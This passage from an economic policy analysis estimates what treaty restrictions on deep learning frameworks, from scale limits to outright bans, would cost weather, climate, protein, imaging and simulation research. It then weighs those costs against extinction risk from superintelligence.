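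The smaller number understates the loss because it covers only the price of the code, while a weather service that lost PyTorch would mainly lose forecasts. And if a ban also covered rewritten versions, nobody could legally replace the code at any price. A useful estimate therefore has to start from what scientists produce with the frameworks.

### The formula

For each field, the cost over ten years is:

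cost = V × s × f × T + P + 10 × C

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The yearly value of the field's output |
| s | The share of that value that depends on deep learning, meaning the part people would lose if they went back to the best older method |
| f | The fraction of that part that the restriction removes |
| T | The years until a legal substitute works |
| P | The labour of moving programs to other software |
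| C | The yearly cost of licences and record-keeping |

The share *s* counts only the gain over the fallback, which can be much smaller than the total benefit. London Economics' *The economic value of the Met Office* (2024) puts the benefits of Britain's weather service at £52.6 billion for 2024 to 2033, compared with having no such service. A "basic" service with poorer forecasts and no climate research would still bring £22.4 billion, so cutting the Met Office to that level would lose £30.2 billion. A weather service without learned models would lose far less, because it would keep its physics models and climate research.

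All the figures below are in dollars, at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, and without any discount for later years.

### Weather, step by step

The World Bank puts the current benefits of weather forecasts and climate prediction at $160 billion a year, according to Brookings' *It's critical that we invest in better global weather and climate observations*. The Bank expects better observations to add about $5 billion, or 3%, by improving the prediction models. Learned models also improve forecasts that already work well, so suppose they add 3% too. The gain over the physics models is then $4.8 billion a year.

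Suppose a framework ban removes 80% of this gain, because weather services could run exported models but not retrain them. Suppose also that licences or special-purpose programs take five years to restore the gain. The loss is 4.8 × 0.8 × 5 = $19.2 billion.

Porting adds little to the total cost. The NICAM port took roughly 200 hours of work and $5,600 of model use, which comes to about $25,000 at $100 an hour. At that rate, porting would cost 500 weather groups $12.5 million. If compliance costs each group $20,000 a year, slightly less than the US government's lowest first-year estimate for its pathogen rules, the 500 groups would spend $100 million over ten years. The total for weather is $19.3 billion, almost all of it from lost forecasts.

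The 3% is the weakest part of the estimate, and other studies help set a range around it. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compares American deaths with next-day temperature forecasts from 2005 to 2017. People died more often when the forecast was too mild, but forecasts that were too extreme did not save lives. Halving the errors would save 2,200 lives a year and be worth $2.1 billion a year to the public, after subtracting what people spend on acting on the forecasts.

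In their theory, the added risk grows with the variance, the average squared error. Halving the errors cuts the variance by 75%. Making them 10% smaller, roughly what ECMWF's learned model achieved, cuts it by 19%, about a quarter as much, so the gain would be worth about $0.5 billion a year in the United States. The country produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests about $2 billion a year worldwide for deaths from heat and cold alone. This is only a rough check, because the learned models help most with forecasts several days ahead.

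In the basic scenario of London Economics' British study, poorer forecasts cost the public £4.2 billion and businesses £4.0 billion over ten years. Britain has about a thirtieth of the world economy, so the same decline everywhere would cost about $32 billion a year. That is a ceiling, because giving up learned models would worsen forecasts much less than going from the Met Office's present forecasts to basic ones. The estimate therefore runs from 1% of the value of forecasts ($1.6 billion a year) to 10% ($16 billion).

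Better hurricane forecasts could push the figure towards the top of that range. According to *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes that reach the United States by 23%, an average of $2 billion per hurricane.

In some places the gain from AI weather forecasting may be close to zero. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics model with its AI model, AIFS, in cities exposed to dangerous weather. In some southern European cities, the physics model caught more of the dangerous events, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms.

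Suppose a city has ten floods a year. The physics model warns of eight and gives ten false alarms, and the learned model warns of six and gives two false alarms. Protection costs $1 million per warning, and an unexpected flood costs $10 million. With the physics model, the city spends $18 million on protection and loses $20 million to unexpected floods, for a total of $38 million. With the learned model, the total is $8 million + $40 million = $48 million. If protection costs $4 million per warning instead, the totals are $92 million with the physics model and $72 million with the learned one. A city with both models would use the cheaper one, so a ban that removed the learned model would cost it nothing in the first case and $20 million a year in the second.

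The $160 billion is also uncertain. WMO's *Hydromet Investments save lives and make economic sense* (2021) gives almost the same figure, $162 billion, as what the world could gain from improving forecasts, warnings and climate information, rather than what it already gains. If that reading is correct and learned models could supply a tenth of the improvement, they would be worth $16 billion a year, the top of the range. *Economic value of weather forecasts*, a review of 175 journal articles, found that estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude even within one part of an industry.

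### Values for the other four fields

**Climate.** In London Economics' basic scenario, closing the Met Office's climate research centre would lose £12.0 billion in benefits over ten years, or £1.2 billion a year. Scaled from Britain to the world, that is about $47 billion a year. Governments still take nearly all their projections from physics models, so I assume that only 1% of this benefit depends on emulators.

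**Proteins.** Frontier Economics' *Open Data* (2026) surveyed more than 2,500 users of the biological databases at EMBL-EBI, the institute that hosts the AlphaFold database and paid for the study. On average, users said they would pay £3,352 a year for access, which probably understates what access is worth to them, since many named what their budgets allowed. Users also said the databases saved them 11 hours a week, which Frontier Economics values at £11.8 billion a year for all 520,000 users, or about £22,700 each. That estimate may be too high, since 27% of those who explained their answer said they could not or would not estimate the time.

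Almost 2 million researchers worked on publications linked directly or indirectly to AlphaFold 2, according to Innovation Growth Lab (2025). If access to such tools is worth £3,352 a year to each of them, the total is about $8.7 billion a year. I assume 10% of this value depends on being able to run or train models, because everyone could still look up the predictions already in the database. The high case instead uses the value of the time saved, which is almost seven times larger.

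These figures include nothing for new medicines, and the evidence so far supports leaving them out. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on other proteins after AlphaFold's release, but they found no such shift in early drug development. A likely reason, given in NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), is that biologists first have to establish that a protein matters in a disease. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

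Google DeepMind (2025) cites Innovation Growth Lab's finding that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, but Hill and Stein found that the overall rate of new structures hardly changed. Both could be true if the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold were already becoming more productive than the rest. Hill and Stein's result is the safer guide to what the whole field would lose.

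**Medical imaging.** Suppose the world has 400,000 radiologists who cost $150,000 a year each, or $60 billion in total, and deep learning saves them 2% of their time, about 50 minutes a week. That time would be worth $1.2 billion a year. Breast screening would account for little of it. The MASAI trial saved 92 readings per 100 women, and the same saving for 50 million women a year would be worth only about $64 million, at a minute per reading. The 2% therefore assumes savings on many other kinds of scan, for which there is much less evidence.

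**Physics simulation.** Frontier Economics converts research time into benefits for society by assuming a 40% yearly return on research spending. If 500,000 people run physics, chemistry and engineering simulations at a cost of $100,000 a year each, their $50 billion of work would return $20 billion a year. If 3% of that return depends on frameworks, mostly for machine-learned models of the forces between atoms, the frameworks' share is $0.6 billion a year.

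| Field | Yearly value (V) | Share that depends on deep learning (s): low, central, high | Yearly gain, $ billion: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | $160 billion (sourced) | 1%, 3%, 10% (3% borrowed from a sourced figure, others assumed) | 1.6, 4.8, 16 |
| Climate | $47 billion (sourced for Britain, scaling assumed) | 0.2%, 1%, 5% (assumed) | 0.1, 0.5, 2.4 |
| Proteins | $8.7 billion, or $59 billion in the high case (calculated from sourced figures) | 3%, 10%, 10% (assumed) | 0.3, 0.9, 5.9 |
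| Medical imaging | $60 billion (assumed) | 0.5%, 2%, 10% (assumed) | 0.3, 1.2, 6.0 |
| Physics simulation | $20 billion (40% return sourced, rest assumed) | 0.5%, 3%, 10% (assumed) | 0.1, 0.6, 2.0 |

### What each restriction would remove

The next table gives the fraction of each yearly gain that a restriction would remove and how long the loss would last. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to fit how each field uses the frameworks.

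| Field | Scale limit, for 10 years | Component control, for 2 years | Development freeze, for 5 years | Framework ban, for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 2% | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| Climate | 2% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Proteins | 5% | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| Medical imaging | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Physics simulation | 2% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The scale limit comes from MIRI's draft and would prevent successors to the largest protein and DNA models. The two years are a guess at how long groups would need to get licences for controlled components or find ways around them. The five years for a freeze cover the second half of the decade, after laboratories have replaced their chips. Medical imaging would lose little under a ban because hospitals can run exported models without a framework.

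The labour and compliance estimates assume 500 research groups in weather, 1,000 in climate, 10,000 each in proteins and physics simulation, and 5,000 in medical imaging. Under a ban, every group would spend $25,000 to port one program and $20,000 a year on compliance. Under component control, 10% of groups would pay for compliance, compared with 2% under a scale limit and none under a freeze. MIRI's draft would also put large clusters under inspection, so the estimates include 1,000 computing centres each hiring one person for this at $200,000 a year. These inputs are also all assumptions, except the figures behind the porting cost.

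The low case uses the low yearly gains and halves everything else, while the high case uses the high gains and doubles everything else. Each cell gives the low, central and high ten-year cost in billions of dollars.

| Field | Scale limit | Component control | Development freeze | Framework ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.2 / 1.0 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 2.4 / 16 | 0.8 / 4.8 / 32 | 3.3 / 19 / 128 |
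| Climate | <0.1 / 0.1 / 1.0 | <0.1 / 0.1 / 1.0 | <0.1 / 0.5 / 4.8 | 0.3 / 2.2 / 20 |
| Proteins | 0.1 / 0.5 / 6.0 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 6.3 | 0.2 / 0.9 / 12 | 1.7 / 5.9 / 52 |
| Medical imaging | <0.1 / <0.1 / <0.1 | <0.1 / 0.1 / 0.2 | <0.1 / 0.6 / 6.0 | 0.7 / 2.3 / 14 |
| Physics simulation | <0.1 / 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 1.2 | <0.1 / 0.6 / 4.0 | 1.3 / 4.1 / 17 |
| Inspection of computing centres | 1.0 / 2.0 / 4.0 | none | none | none |
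| **Total** | **1.3 / 3.7 / 18** | **0.8 / 3.6 / 25** | **1.1 / 7.4 / 59** | **7.3 / 34 / 230** |

The extremes are unlikely, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. The central figures are more useful for comparing the restrictions than for predicting the total cost. A ban would cost about nine times as much as a scale limit, and more than half the cost of the scale limit comes from inspecting computing centres. A limit at 10²⁵ operations, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would cost these fields almost nothing, because no known model in any of them is that large.

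Weather accounts for 57% of the cost of a ban but fewer than 2% of the research groups, so automatically exempting weather services and their research partners would cut the total from $34 billion to about $14 billion. In physics simulation, porting and compliance ($2.3 billion) would cost more than the lost research ($1.8 billion), because so many small groups would need licences.

### Which assumptions matter most

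The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Range | Cost of a framework ban, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the value of forecasts that depends on learned models | 1% to 10% | 21 to 79 |
| Years until a substitute works, in every field | 2.5 to 10 | 20 to 62 |
| Yearly gain from protein models | $0.3 billion to $5.9 billion | 31 to 54 |
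| Compliance cost per group | $10,000 to $40,000 a year | 31 to 39 |
| Radiologists' time saved | 0.5% to 10% | 33 to 39 |
| Porting cost per group | $10,000 to $100,000 | 33 to 36 |

Porting costs hardly matter, so even much better coding agents would save little money directly. They could help more by shortening the wait for a substitute framework, but only if the law allowed a substitute. Otherwise scientists would have to wait for licences, and much of the loss to research would depend on how quickly the licensing office worked.

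### Costs that are hard to price

Some students would never enter these fields. A university can now teach PyTorch to anyone who enrols, but under a ban it might need a licence for each student. If the licence took three months, as one for Schedule I drugs does, a doctoral student would lose about 6% of a four-year degree, and many would choose another subject. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that too few scientists already have the computing training to use machine learning well. Losing five years' worth of students would affect a field for decades, well beyond the period the table covers.

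Research would also concentrate in large institutes. A $20,000 compliance bill is 10% of the budget of a group that spends $200,000 a year, but 0.4% of the budget of one that spends $5 million. The stem cell limits had a similar effect. Channing and Ghosh think unequal access to computing already concentrates power in privileged institutions.

Poorer countries could lose the most relative to their incomes. A conventional weather model may need hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure, while some learned models run on a desktop computer, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). *Weather intelligence* (Rogers, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) recommends using machine learning in South Asia to turn global forecasts into local ones, which is cheaper than running a separate regional model.

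India's 2025 monsoon forecasts show how much a small programme can do. The monsoon reached southern India early that year and then stalled. The forecasts predicted the pause three weeks ahead, and the Innovation Commission says farmers had no other forecast of it. Such warnings matter because seeds sown just before a dry spell may not germinate. The programme cost about $1 million for 38 million farmers, or about $0.027 each.

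Four randomised trials of other forecasts found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. If the Indian farmers gained only $5 each, the total would be $190 million, nearly 200 times the cost. That is 4% of the central estimate for weather, although $5 means far more to a poor farmer than to a European electricity company. The $190 million is only an illustration, because none of the four trials tested this forecast and the Innovation Commission promotes such programmes.

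### How the estimate could be much too low

The table assumes that the yearly gains stay constant, but they have been growing quickly. Among proteins without an earlier structure, the relative increase in research that Hill and Stein measured had passed 35% by 2024, and weather services have only just started using learned models in operational forecasting. If every gain grew by 20% a year, a five-year ban would cost about $47 billion instead of $34 billion. If the gains doubled every year, it would cost about $180 billion.

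Research also keeps producing returns for decades after it is done. Frontier Economics estimates that £6.3 billion in yearly returns is worth £14 billion to £44 billion over the life of the knowledge, or about two to seven times as much. With the same multiplier, a ban would cost physics simulation $6 billion to $15 billion instead of $4 billion. The five fields also leave out genomics, astronomy, neuroscience and most of the engineering that uses frameworks.

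The wording of a treaty could make a restriction much more costly. *Article VIII*, from another version of the draft treaty, restricts improvements to frontier methods that would raise "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Unlike the version by Scher and colleagues, it doesn't require the improvement to be large, so a faster attention kernel for protein models could fall under that clause. A treaty meant as a scale limit would then work partly as a development freeze, at twice the cost in the central estimate.

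The burden on permitted research might also last more than ten years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. Without such a plan, a ban could continue after the danger had passed.

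### Is the cost worth bearing?

Even the high estimate of a ban's cost is tiny compared with the harm of human extinction. A ban would cost about $3.4 billion a year in the central case, or about 0.003% of the world's output, and $23 billion a year in the high case. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. For the whole world, that would be more than $1 trillion a year, over 40 times the cost of a ban in the high case.

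The model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) implies that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even if the risk were only about 1%. Scher and colleagues make the same point without a model. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that governments already strictly regulate dangers, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

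A break-even calculation strengthens the case for a ban. Figures from Shrader and colleagues imply a value of nearly $10 million per American life. At a world average of only $1 million, the lives of eight billion people are worth $8 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A ban costing $34 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about four in a million. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is a serious danger and that a ban would help at all should accept that price.

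However, the large sums in those studies are for removing the danger, and a framework ban would remove very little of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares a risky future with one in which a good outcome is certain. If a government already limited chips and training runs, a ban would probably add little, because it would be so easy to evade. To justify its extra cost over a scale limit, about $30 billion, the ban would also need to reduce the risk by about four in a million, and nobody can measure whether it would.

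Banning the frameworks could also make extinction more likely by reducing support for prohibiting superintelligence. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and including a framework ban made governments one percentage point less likely to adopt the treaty, because weather services, hospitals and universities campaigned against it. The ban would then raise the expected risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, or 1,000 in a million. That is about 250 times the reduction in risk that would justify the $30 billion cost. For someone who wants to prevent superintelligence, the opposition a framework ban would create is therefore a much stronger argument against the ban than its monetary cost.
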